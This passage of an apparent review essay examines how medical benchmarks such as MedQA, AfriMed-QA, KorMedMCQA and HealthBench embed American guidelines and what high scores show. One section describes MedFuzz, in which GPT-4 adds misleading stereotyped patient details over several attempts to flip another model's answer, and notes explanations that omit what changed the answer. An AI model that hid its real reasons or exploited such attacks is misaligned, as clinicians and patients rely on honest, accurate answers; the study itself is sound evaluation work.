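| Nguyen and colleagues | Same cases, with no country named | Models cite American and British guidelines more accurately than Irish or Norwegian ones | Which guidelines the wrong answers follow |
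| Pavone and colleagues | None | How specialists rate answers about European cancer guidance | Whether the errors are American |
| *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* | No separate American score | Some mismatches are uncertain answers | Whether the firm but wrong answers follow another country's guideline |
| *Evaluating the quality of ChatGPT-generated medical information on major ophthalmic conditions* | American guideline for one condition only | Agreement with the guideline chosen for each condition | Whether ChatGPT prefers American guidance to NICE |
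| *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese* | No second guideline for the same questions | Models can match a guideline closely in Traditional Chinese | Which guideline they would follow in a conflict |
| Johnson and Gaissmaier | American guidance is the standard | Models often depart from American recommendations too | Whether they prefer American advice when guidelines conflict |

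## American assumptions in MedQA and other USMLE-based questions

Multiple-choice exams used to score models come with an answer key, often with no note of whose guideline the answers follow. Most studies that use MedQA test models on its American questions.

### How Jin and colleagues built MedQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of 61,097 questions in three languages, to test whether a program could search medical textbooks and reason from what it found.

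| Part | Language | Source | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | Three exam-preparation websites | 12,723 | 21% |
| Mainland China | Simplified Chinese | One question-bank website | 34,251 | 56% |
| Taiwan | Traditional Chinese | Official exam papers | 14,123 | 23% |

The American questions come from the preparation services Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, and the collection mixes real exam questions with mock ones. The team removed duplicates and deleted one wrong option at random from each American and mainland Chinese question, leaving four. They set aside 10% of each part for testing, which is 1,273 questions in the American part.

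Taiwan's medical students prepare from the same textbooks as American students, so Jin and colleagues used the same 18 English textbooks for the American and Taiwanese parts of MedQA. Two doctors found enough evidence in those books to answer 88% of a sample of American questions and 87% of a sample of Taiwanese questions. American teaching may therefore have influenced the Taiwanese questions too.

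The US part of MedQA is the smallest of the three, but researchers now usually mean that part when they write "MedQA". *KorMedMCQA* (2024), which presents a Korean benchmark, describes MedQA simply as based on the US medical exam and as the most commonly used benchmark of its kind. In *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023) chose only the English questions because they require broad knowledge and because American students must pass a similar exam to become doctors.

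The American questions were also the hardest in 2020, when the best program scored 36.7% on them, compared with 42.0% on Taiwan's and 70.1% on mainland China's. They look more like clinical work, too. In samples of 100 questions from each set, 98 of the American ones described a patient, compared with 31 from Taiwan and 25 from mainland China. These are plausible reasons for choosing the American questions, though nobody seems to have studied why "MedQA" came to mean only them.

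### What the exam certifies

The USMLE has three parts, called Steps. According to USMLE's *Step 3 Content Outline and Specifications*, the expected outcome of the whole process is a general unrestricted license.

An American standard is correct for licensing doctors in the United States. A doctor who will work in Ohio needs to know when American law requires a report of suspected abuse and what American guidelines recommend for a blood pressure of 134/84. If the exam also accepted answers based on NICE guidelines, it would pass doctors who knew the rules of another health system. The American standard becomes a problem when someone uses the same questions to judge a chatbot's advice to a patient in Leeds.

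In its official content outline, USMLE (2024) says it will review exam content as practice guidelines change. MedQA's questions date from 2020 or earlier and get no such review, so some of its answers may now be out of date even in the United States. For example, the answer to a question about drugs for stage 1 hypertension may still use the risk threshold from before the 2025 American guideline lowered it, so a model that followed the current guideline could be marked wrong.

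### Types of American assumption

Some topics in the exam outline depend on national rules. The outline lists routine vaccinations for every age group, and its section on social sciences covers Medicare and Medicaid (the two main public insurance programs), deductibles, insurers' networks of doctors and the federal privacy law HIPAA. It also lists the legal duty to report abuse.

The table gives an example of each type of assumption. Four questions paraphrase real MedQA items, and the others are invented to fit topics in the outline. *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, by Jin and colleagues, includes the questions about the smoker, the holiday infection and the newborn. The antibiotic question appears in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, listed under the paper's title.

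| Assumption | Example question | American answer | What may differ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | A 67-year-old smoker sees a new doctor. Which test does he need? (MedQA) | Abdominal ultrasound | Which patients get the scan, and at what age |
| Vaccines | Which vaccines should a healthy two-month-old get? (invented) | Those on the American schedule | The vaccines and their timing |
| First-line drugs | A woman who is 22 weeks pregnant feels burning when she urinates. Which antibiotic should she take? (MedQA) | Nitrofurantoin | Drug resistance, licensing and national preference |
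| Consent | An unconscious patient has left no instructions. Who decides about surgery that can wait a day? (invented) | Usually a close relative | Whether relatives decide or only give their views |
| Reporting | A child has unexplained burns, and the parents ask the doctor to tell nobody. What should the doctor do? (invented) | Report it to child protective services | Who has to report, and to which agency |
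| Insurance and referral | A patient wants to see a specialist outside the insurer's network. What should the doctor explain? (invented) | The patient may have to pay more | Whether networks exist, and who can refer |
| Disease frequency | A man has painful urination after unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. What is the cause? (MedQA) | Chlamydia | How likely the other causes are |
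| Names and units | The newborn son of a woman with diabetes becomes jittery and shakes. Why? (MedQA) | Overgrowth of the insulin-producing cells in his pancreas | Only the units |

The screening question never mentions the United States. The patient feels well apart from a mild cough and frequent urination, and the exam-taker is supposed to notice that his age, sex and smoking make him due for a scan of the main artery in his abdomen. One of the wrong options, a colonoscopy, also depends on a national schedule. His records show a normal colonoscopy four years ago, so another is unnecessary only where doctors leave more than four years between tests.

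The antibiotic question also offers ampicillin, ceftriaxone and doxycycline. Doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, but the choice among the other three depends partly on which bacteria are common locally and which drugs pharmacies stock. *PersianMedQA* (2025) describes a similar question from an Iranian exam, which models answered correctly only in Persian.

An assumption may not affect the answer. Chlamydia is the best of the four options for the man almost anywhere, because his symptoms began three days ago, soon after unprotected sex. This holds even though some doctors may take tuberculosis more seriously as a cause of white blood cells with a negative culture if it is common where they work. The question about the newborn gives his weight in pounds and his mother's blood sugar in milligrams per deciliter. A British doctor would have to convert a reading of 120 to about 6.7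 millimoles per liter, but would reach the same diagnosis.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, uses a similar list of 14 labels, including drugs, guidelines, referral, insurance, law, screening, vaccination and disease frequency. Under its instructions, a conversation counts as usable once translated if it needs only a unit conversion or a new emergency number.

A legal question can have a medical answer, so it is easy to miss that the answer depends on a national rule. For example, the outline includes the diagnosis of brain death, and French law is stricter about further tests than American practice. An exam question about the next step in that diagnosis would look like a neurology question, even though its answer would depend on a statute.

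### One question under three guidelines

Blood pressure guidelines for older people differ enough between countries to show how a sound answer based on non-American guidelines would be scored on a USMLE-based exam. The question below is invented, but its targets come from current guidelines.

A fit 82-year-old woman lives alone and takes one blood pressure drug without side effects. Her clinic reading has stayed at 144/82 for several months. The options are (A) continue the same treatment, (B) strengthen the treatment, (C) stop the drug, and (D) order a brain scan.

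| Country | Target for this patient | Answer | Mark under an American key |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Below 130/80 | B | 1 |
| Japan | Below 130/80 | B | 1 |
| England | Below 150/90 | A | 0 |

The English doctor reads the case correctly and follows NICE, but scores zero, the same as someone who stops the drug for no reason. A researcher can't distinguish the two from the total score alone. The Japanese doctor gets the mark without using an American guideline, so a correct answer does not show that a model prefers American advice.

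If the question were set in Leeds, the correct answer would be A. USMLE writers don't need to specify the country because everyone who takes the exam knows it is for the United States. A model given the question without any mention of the exam has to infer the country from the wording and units.

### How many questions depend on the country

No researcher appears to have counted the MedQA questions that would have a different correct answer in another country. The closest figure comes from *Global MMLU* (2024), for which annotators marked the questions that required cultural or regional knowledge in MMLU, a general benchmark that includes medical subjects. They marked many humanities questions but generally not the medical ones. But annotators could easily overlook a question about blood pressure, which seems to be universal science unless the reader knows that thresholds differ between countries.

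*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) uses a better test for this purpose. The test is whether the same question could plausibly appear in several regions and have different correct answers because local rules differ. Clinicians from two or three countries could apply it to the 1,273 American test questions in MedQA. The 2024 predecessor, *INCLUDE*, labeled whole exams by subject, classifying anatomy as independent of region and local clinical practice as dependent on it. Labeling whole exams would be too coarse for MedQA, which mixes both kinds of question.

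Doctors' disagreement with the MedQA answer key can't be used to count the questions that depend on American practice. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions without seeing the key, and each agreed with it only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time. Some had trained in British practice. However, the team had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4, which had answered 80% of them incorrectly. When both clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the question was difficult, the key was wrong or British practice differed.

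The share of questions whose answers depend on national guidelines is probably fairly small, since some questions test biology that is the same in every country. A MedQA question quoted by Shaier and colleagues describes a young man who has drunk heavily and asks which chemical reaction becomes more likely in his liver as alcohol breaks down. Another, in Jin and colleagues' paper, describes muscle wasting and weakness and asks for the associated gene mutation.

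Much of the American part of MedQA is probably basic science, because two of the three web pages its questions came from were for Step 1, the foundational science exam. USMLE's *Step 1 Content Outline and Specifications* lists pathology as 45–55% of the exam and physiology as 30–40%, though the categories overlap.

Diagnosis mostly transfers too, because the same symptoms usually point to the same disease. In the antibiotic study by Nguyen and colleagues, models diagnosed infections about equally well by all four countries' standards, but their choices of drug and dose met some countries' standards better than others. The exceptions are conditions that committees define differently, such as hypertension. Bui and colleagues' claim that medical questions rarely have a single correct answer is fair for many questions about when to treat, but too strong for much of an exam like the USMLE.

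If 5% of the American test questions (about 64) had answers that depended on the country, a model that gave sound British answers to them could lose up to five percentage points. Readers would probably take the lower score as a sign that the model knew less medicine.

### Patient details that exam writers leave out

The National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-writes the USMLE, also has rules about what a question may reveal. Question writers can mention a patient's origin, income or habits to make a wrong option tempting, but only if the detail counts as clinical evidence, and they must not encourage reasoning from stereotypes. Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) point out in *MedFuzz* that these limits carry over to MedQA but not to a clinic, where a doctor sees far more about the patient and may type it all into a chatbot.

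In one test, GPT-4 added misleading personal details to 1,181 American MedQA questions without changing the correct answer. It had up to five attempts per question to make the tested model answer incorrectly, and could read that model's reasoning after each failed attempt. One question described a six-year-old boy with clear signs of sickle cell disease. After GPT-4 added that his immigrant parents were poor, often took him to hospital for minor ailments and believed in herbal remedies, the tested model changed its answer to a different blood disorder.

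Accuracy fell with each extra attempt, though by less each time. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored close to the human exam-taker average of 76.6%. When the added details changed an answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the model's explanation mentioned none of them 10% to 20% of the time.

Some of the details were medically relevant as well as stereotyped. The edited question about the boy also gave him a sibling with an inherited blood disorder and parents from a region where another one was common, and a doctor would reasonably consider both. Of the four hand-picked examples the researchers tested for statistical significance, only this one reached the usual threshold. A later study, *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026), added cultural details about three minority groups to 150 MedQA questions and also found lower accuracy.

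Neither study tested national guidelines, since every edit was meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Both show that high MedQA scores come from questions about patients with unusually few complicating details. Exam writers have to limit such details, including a migrant's country of origin, which may affect both the likely diagnosis and the standard of care the patient expects.

### Answer keys as a training signal

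MedQA's answer key can affect a model directly when developers train on it. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, translated 141,735 exam questions into Swedish to train two small models that hospitals could run on their own computers. About 85% of the questions came from Indian entrance exams and about 14% from MedQA, counting a second copy of its training questions filed under another name. The correct options stayed the same after translation.

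The team trained the models in two ways:

- In the first, the model saw a question and learned to produce the letter of the keyed option.

- In the second, two larger models wrote up to five worked solutions to each question. The team kept a solution only if its final answer matched the key, and the small model learned to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer.

The second method could teach the small model the American target and the argument for it. Suppose a larger model answered the question about the 82-year-old woman by explaining that her blood pressure was already below the English target. The filter would discard that answer, however good its reasoning, and keep one that argued for a target of 130/80.

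Training on worked solutions raised the best 1.2-billion-parameter model from 23.5% to 52.0% on the Swedish version of the benchmark. Training on answer letters alone raised Swedish scores by at most 9.4 points. The best version of each model also gained 28 to 44 points on two sets of questions originally written in Swedish, which suggests that most of what it learned was useful in Sweden. But the models started from very low scores, and the published comparison does not give separate results for questions where Swedish guidelines disagree with the answer key. Molavi and colleagues removed training questions if the translation might have changed the answer, but they did not check whether accurately translated answers were correct in Swedish practice.

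A developer can also use the answer key as a reward in reinforcement learning, although Molavi and colleagues did not. The reward is 1 for the keyed option and 0 for any other, like a rubric with a single criterion. If a model answers the question about the 82-year-old eight times, choosing B six times and A twice, the average reward is 0.75, so training that compares each answer with the average makes B more likely. Once all eight answers are B, every reward equals the average and the question has no further effect. A model that already matches nearly the whole key therefore learns little more from it, whether the keyed answers are specific to American practice or apply everywhere.

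Exam answer keys can also enter other medical datasets. For *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for finding mistakes in clinical notes, annotators took patient descriptions from MedQA and inserted a wrong answer into some of them. They excluded questions that were ambiguous or had faulty answers, but a clear question with the correct answer for the United States can still have a different answer in England. A note that recommended the English answer would be marked as containing an error, and a model trained to find such errors could learn to flag good care in England.

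Developers who use the answer key only for testing can still choose which model to release based on its score. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) describes a medical dataset in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Its evaluation uses 325 machine-translated questions based on the USMLE. The largest group, 122 questions, comes from Step 3, which covers treatment decisions and patient management. A team that chose between two Tetun models by this score could favor the one that knew more American practice over one better suited to a clinic in Dili.

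### What a score above 90% shows

According to Ness and colleagues, GPT-4 had already reached 90.2% on MedQA with elaborate prompting. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that by January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had scored 96.0% and DeepSeek-R1 92.4%. Models with such scores can recall a great deal of medicine and apply it to short written cases, but they may not perform at expert level even by American standards. On the harder text questions introduced in *MedXpertQA*, o1 scored only 44.7% and DeepSeek-R1 37.8%.

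The last few points of a MedQA score are hard to interpret because some of the questions are faulty. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found MedQA questions that nobody could answer as written. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google asked 18 primary care physicians to check the questions for missing information, wrong answers and ambiguity. It chose American doctors because the questions follow the USMLE. They were well placed to catch errors by American standards, but had no reason to object to an answer that was right only in the United States.

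DeepSeek-R1's high MedQA score guarantees little about how well it follows foreign guidelines. In the imaging study by Bazerbachi and colleagues, it followed American guidelines far more often than others when the prompt named the guidelines. The imaging questions were more specialized than most of MedQA, so a somewhat lower score was likely, but difficulty alone would not explain the large gap between American and other guidelines.

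Translating the exam doesn't adapt its answers to local medical practice. When Molavi and colleagues gave two proprietary models the questions in Swedish instead of English, the models' scores fell by only 0.3 and 1.4 points, which shows that they understand medical Swedish. But the answer key was still foreign, so a score of 95% in Swedish would not mean that 95% of the answers were right for a patient in Sweden.

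A high score on an American exam does not show that a model has an American default, because the American answer is the correct one there. A model that gave American answers for patients everywhere could score just as high as one that adjusted its answers to the country. To look for a default, a researcher could select the questions whose answers depend on the country and write three versions of each, one set in the United States, one in another country and one with no location, with a separate answer key for each named country. A model that had learned both countries' standards would change its answer when the country changed.

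## What medical exams from other countries show

Researchers in many countries have turned their countries' medical exams into benchmarks, with answer keys that follow local teaching and law. A model that does well on MedQA but badly on one of these exams may know too little about medicine in that country. The gap between the scores doesn't show that the model gave American answers, just as a low score in a guideline audit doesn't, and it can have causes unrelated to guidelines.

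### The main exams

Most medical benchmarks for language models still use English. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) counts 56, of which 45 use English and 17 use Chinese. Languages such as Arabic, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi typically appear in only two to six.

Translating an English benchmark is cheaper than building a local one. *VM14K* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark covering 34 medical topics, uses local teaching material because translation often makes terms inconsistent or ambiguous. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) collects questions from African medical schools. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) uses China's licensing exam, and *KokushiMD-10* (2025) uses ten Japanese licensing exams. *PeruMedQA* (2025) and *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) use specialty exams from Peru and Poland, respectively. The table lists these with the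 other main collections.

| Country | Benchmark | What it contains | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 countries, mostly African | AfriMed-QA | 15,275 questions, including 3,910 multiple-choice questions from experts (2024) | English |
| South Korea | KorMedMCQA | 7,469 questions from licensing exams for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists, 2012–2024 | Korean |
| Japan | IgakuQA | The national licensing exam for doctors | Japanese |
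| Japan | KokushiMD-10 | Licensing exams for ten professions, with images (2025) | Japanese |
| India | MedMCQA | 193,155 questions from medical entrance exams (2022) | English |
| China | CMExam | The national medical licensing exam, with difficulty ratings (2023) | Chinese |
| Spain | HeadQA | Exams for health professionals (2019) | Spanish, with an English version |
| France | FrenchMedMCQA | Multiple-choice exam questions (2023) | French |
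| Sweden | MedQA-SWE | Nearly 3,200 questions from the test for doctors trained outside the EU and EEA (2024) | Swedish |
| Poland | Polish specialist exams | Includes 8,062 questions in 68 specialties, 2008–2024, with human results | Polish |
| Peru | PeruMedQA | 8,380 questions from specialty exams, 2018–2025 | Spanish |

(A single year in brackets is the year of publication.)

### African questions and MedQA

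Professors at medical schools in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa supplied the expert questions in AfriMed-QA. Contributors had instructions to favor questions relevant to African health care and to leave out USMLE preparation material.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 88.1% on MedQA and 79.3% on these expert questions, a drop of 8.9 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped 5.6 points, from 83.3% to 77.7%. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the drop may reflect bias in the models' training data. However, 8 of the 29 models scored higher on the African questions than on MedQA, including the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B, which gained 8.0 points. Most models are trained on broadly similar text, so a shortage of African medicine in that text should have lowered nearly all the scores.

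The team also looked separately at questions that mention an African city or country, such as one about a 50-year-old patient who had recently traveled to Uganda. The models did better on these than on the expert questions or on questions that named no African place. If the models lacked local knowledge, they should have done worst on these questions. The team calls the result counterintuitive, and points out that trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, so those questions may have been easier.

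A place name in a question can also reveal the answer. One sample question in the paper asks which disease "prevalent in Africa" comes from a parasite that tsetse flies carry, and the correct option is "African trypanosomiasis". A model can answer that correctly with very little knowledge of African health care.

Scores differed more between African countries than between AfriMed-QA and MedQA. GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan expert questions correctly but 70% of the South African ones. There were just 54 South African questions, all on pediatrics, a subject in which models did poorly. The choice of subjects can therefore change a score by more than the 8.9 points between GPT-4o's AfriMed-QA and MedQA scores.

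### Korean and American licensing exams

*KorMedMCQA* tests 59 models on the Korean exams of 2022 to 2024, after showing each model five solved questions from the 2021 exams. The Korean team also collected the models' MedQA scores. The paper's main figures are averages across the four professions' exams, but the doctors' exam is the closest match to the USMLE.

| Model | Korean doctors' exam | MedQA | Difference in points |
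|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.4% | 94.2% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 83.0% | +5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 87.0% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.3% | 76.7% | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.2% | 79.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 63.3% | −22.6 |

The strongest models had almost no gap by 2024, and two of them did better in Korean. The small Llama model's score was more than 22 points lower in Korean. Human candidates for the doctors' exam averaged 79.7%.

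The team then tested whether models rank in the same order on the two exams. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.76 between the Korean exams and MedQA, and 0.93 between MedQA and MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark in English. The team concludes that MedQA is a poor substitute for a Korean exam.

That conclusion is sound for anyone choosing a model for a Korean hospital, but it doesn't show that Korean medicine is the reason the rankings differ. The Korean exams also correlated less well than MedQA did with every general English benchmark tested. Models vary in how well they read Korean, and that alone would change the ranking. A comparison in the same paper supports this explanation. EEVE is a version of the model SOLAR with extra training in Korean, none of it specifically medical. It averaged 54.9% on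 the four Korean exams, against 48.9% for SOLAR, but scored a point lower on MedQA.

### Scores in 2026

The gap on African questions has not closed. Molavi and colleagues translated ten English-language sets of medical questions into Swedish and also published the models' English scores on each set. The table shows these scores for the models that reason before they answer, except the two smallest.

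| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 81.0% | −15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 84.5% | −10.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.7% | 76.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93.0% | 80.1% | −12.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.8% | 78.3% | −14.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 79.5% | −13.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored 8 points higher on MedQA than GPT-4o had in 2024, but only about 2 points higher on African questions, so the measured gap between the two nearly doubled. This is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the 2026 test used at most 174 African questions, which gives each African score a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the questions were a different selection from those used in 2024. The results are still good evidence that a gap remains.

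On Spanish exams, by contrast, the best models do about as well as on American ones. *HealMed* (2026) includes questions from the Spanish HeadQA and the American MedQA in a nine-language benchmark. In English, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.0% on the Spanish exam and 98.7% on the American one. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% and 92.0%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.7% on both, and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better on the Spanish exam. The percentages correspond to 75 questions per exam, so the largest of these differences is two questions. Results were slightly less even on MedExpQA, another set of Spanish exam questions, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.3%, or four fewer correct answers than on MedQA.

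Neither study tested the Korean exams. On those exams, o1-preview's score was already within two points of its MedQA score in 2024, so the best models had little gap left to close.

### Language

Language is the easiest explanation to isolate, because researchers can ask a model the same question in two languages and use the same answer key. Molavi and colleagues tested models on 9,733 questions in English and Swedish. When models answered without reasoning first, the smaller ones scored up to 12.4 points lower in Swedish. When models reasoned first, none scored more than 2.7 points lower. Five of the six open models that could reason almost always began by restating the Swedish question in English.

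Models lose much more accuracy in languages with less text online. Across 14 models in *HealMed*, average accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five proprietary models lost far less accuracy than the others.

Translation can cause part of any such loss. HealMed compared machine translations with versions revised by bilingual medical experts. The revisions changed scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. A 5-point gap on a machine-translated exam may therefore be weak evidence about the model.

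Testing in a language other than English cannot explain the African gap, because AfriMed-QA and MedQA are both in English. It could explain much of the Korean gap for small models. Translating the Korean exams into English and retesting the same models would help settle this.

### Local law and guidelines

To isolate the effect of local rules, researchers would separate exam questions that have the same answer everywhere from those whose answer depends on the country. If local rules caused the gap, models would do as well on the universal questions as on MedQA and score lower on the others.

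Olatunji and colleagues came close to making such a split. Clinicians rated the models' answers for correctness on a scale of 1 to 5, and rated how much local African expertise each question required. GPT-4o averaged 4.72 over all its multiple-choice answers and 4.76 over those where the clinician saw some need for local expertise. The corresponding averages were 4.69 and 4.60 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 4.63 and 4.59 for human answers. These differences are tiny, which counts against the local explanation. But any rating above the minimum put a question in the local group, so the group probably includes many questions that required little local expertise.

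The Korean evidence suggests the opposite. The Korean team had three leading models explain their answers, then picked 200 questions that at least two of them had answered incorrectly. A doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and a dentist each reviewed 50.

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing clinical knowledge | 36% |
| Missing knowledge of Korean laws and regulations | 34% |
| Faulty clinical reasoning | 24% |
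| Faulty question | 4% |
| Faulty answer key | 2% |

A third of the errors is a large share, but it may amount to only a few points on the exam. If a model misses 10% of the questions and a third of those concern regulations, it loses about 3 percentage points on local rules. The review covered four professions, so the share may be different for doctors alone.

*Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023) reports the same weakness on Polish exams, where medical law was a particularly weak subject across models. The researchers suspect that the training text mixes laws from many countries, especially the United States, while the exam covers only Polish law. Of the exam studies, this one comes closest to describing an American default, but only as a suspicion. Neither this study nor the Korean one reports whether the models' wrong answers matched American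 law.

Treatment guidelines are harder to pick out than laws. The Korean team gives the example of acute pyelonephritis, a kidney infection for which the American and Korean guidelines differ. The team's error review has no category for answers based on foreign guidelines, so a model that followed the American one might count as lacking clinical knowledge.

A low score on treatment questions does not by itself show that a model followed a foreign guideline either. Molavi and colleagues pooled several exams, including many USMLE-style questions, and sorted them by question type. Eight open models averaged 73% on basic science and 55% on the next step in a patient's care. Management decisions are hard for models in general, so an exam with more of them will produce lower scores whichever country it comes from.

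### Difficulty

Human results offer a way to tell whether a model scores lower on another country's exam because the exam is harder or because it is foreign. Researchers could match questions from two exams by the share of candidates who answered them correctly, then compare the models on the matched questions. CMExam bases its difficulty ratings on human results, and the Polish benchmark compares models with human candidates. The 2023 Polish study found that models did better on questions that candidates found easier.

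Nobody seems to have matched a foreign exam with MedQA in this way. The Korean team gives average scores for human candidates on the Korean exams but not on MedQA, so its results don't show which exam is harder for people. Even with both averages, the comparison would be imperfect because the candidates trained in different systems. Korean students have studied Korean law, for example, so an exam that covers it can be easy for them and hard for a model.

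The number of answer options also affects scores. MedQA questions have four, while the Korean questions and about nine in ten questions in a 3,000-question sample from AfriMed-QA have five. A model that knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 85% with four options and 84% with five. If it knew only 40%, it would score 55% and 52%. The effect is small for strong models but large enough to account for some of the lower scores among weak ones.

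### Errors in the answer key

Errors in an exam's answer key limit how high any model can score. Local clinicians can measure this effect by checking the questions that models get wrong, as the Korean reviewers did. Those reviewers attributed 6% of the model errors they examined to the key or the question, too few to explain much of a gap in scores.

The African questions should be checked in the same way. All six models in the 2026 table, which come from several companies, scored between 76% and 85% on them, and the 2024 models were already close to 80%. This plateau could mean that the models all lack the same local knowledge, or that a fair number of the keyed answers are wrong or disputable. Errors in the expert questions are harder to spot because the professors who wrote them supplied answers without explanations.

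*PeruMedQA* identifies 190 questions, or 2.3% of the total, that none of the tested models answered correctly. These questions are worth reviewing first, because each is likely to be very hard, to depend on a national rule, or to have the wrong answer marked as correct. A Peruvian specialist could tell which in a few minutes per question.

### Leaked questions

A model's training text may include an exam and its answers. Such leaks could create a gap between exam scores where there is no difference in medical knowledge. MedQA has been public since 2020, and websites and other datasets have copied it many times. If a model has memorized part of MedQA and none of a newer foreign exam, its score on the foreign exam will look too low.

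The usual way to check whether exam questions leaked into a model's training text is to compare its scores on exams from before and after that text ends. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Spanish Medical Intern Resident (MIR) Examination* (2025) used the Spanish exams of 2024 and 2025, which are recent enough to lower the risk of a leak. A lower score on the newer exam would suggest a leak, unless human candidates also found that exam harder.

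The gap between scores on AfriMed-QA and MedQA may be partly due to MedQA questions leaking into training data. In 2024, Olatunji and colleagues were confident that no GPT model had trained on their new questions, but they could not say the same of MedQA. By 2026 the African questions had been public for two years, and the gap remained. The Korean team expected its questions to leak after release and planned to add new ones every year.

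Researchers can search training data for copies of test questions only when they control that data. Molavi and colleagues found near copies of 11 of their 9,733 test questions in the data they used to train their small models, and removing them changed the overall Swedish score by less than 0.01 points. They could not search the text that the original models had learned from.

### What a passing score proves

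According to *KokushiMD-10*, GPT-4o passed 70% of the Japanese exams. A pass shows that a model can pick enough correct options on a country's exam, but the model could still be ignorant of a good deal of the material. If a tenth of an exam concerned national law, a model could get all of those questions wrong and still pass comfortably.

Exams also give models a lot of help that patients do not. A Korean exam question is written in Korean and often mentions Korean institutions. In the KorMedMCQA tests, it also followed five other Korean questions with their answers. The correct rule is among the options, so the model only has to select it. Someone in Seoul who types a question in English provides none of this help. A model could pick the Korean rule from a list and still give that person the American one, much as the imaging models usually gave American advice when the prompt named no guideline.

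AfriMed-QA hints that models that do well on exams do not necessarily fit their answers to the local context. Besides the exam questions, its contributors wrote 10,000 questions of the kind that patients ask, and people without medical training rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.3 for relevance and 4.2 for helpfulness, but only 1.9 for how well its answers reflected the local African context, which was the highest local score of the 16 models. Many of the questions, such as which foods to avoid with a stomach ulcer, may need little local detail, and an answer with none is not necessarily American. Still, African raters gave low local scores even to models that answered more than three-quarters of the expert questions correctly.

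A direct test would reuse national exam questions that a model has answered correctly. Researchers would select those that depend on a local rule, remove the answer options and rewrite each question as a patient's message, naming the country in half of them. If the model gave the local answer only when the message named the country, it can apply the rule but doesn't by default. If it failed with and without the country named, it probably needed the options to answer correctly on the exam.

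## Whose standards HealthBench's criteria contain

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025, has no exam answer key, so any national assumptions would be in its criteria. Studies from India and Japan have found some criteria that require American facts even though the user never mentions the United States, and others that penalize a reply for being short or leaving out a warning. A low score does not show which kind of criterion the reply failed.

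### How the points work

HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or about ten each. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the tested model replies once. GPT-4.1 is the grader, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the formula:

score = points from all the criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points available

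They tested their own company's medical assistant on the benchmark. In one conversation, a clinician describes a patient with hemophilia, a bleeding disorder, whose blood pressure keeps falling after a bleed into a joint.

| Criterion | Points | Assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
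| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | 7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |
| Total out of a possible 25 | | −3 |

The reply scores −3/25, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help and otherwise given the same advice, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68, which is 0.80 higher.

The first criterion mentions 911, but it also accepts a call to intensive care staff or a hospital's rapid response team, "depending on the setting". A doctor in Osaka could therefore follow a reply that met this criterion without calling 911.

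Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% each applied to only one conversation, and the rest came from 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. Country-specific details are more likely in the single-conversation criteria, because shared criteria have to suit many different users.

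When a criterion is very general, the grader has to decide which standard to apply. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, the assistant called a blood pressure of 142/89 "slightly elevated" and recommended lifestyle changes to prevent hypertension. It received full marks for accuracy under a criterion they summarize as a factually correct, safe and complete response. Yet a systolic reading of 142 is above the clinic threshold for hypertension in the American, European, British and Japanese guidelines.

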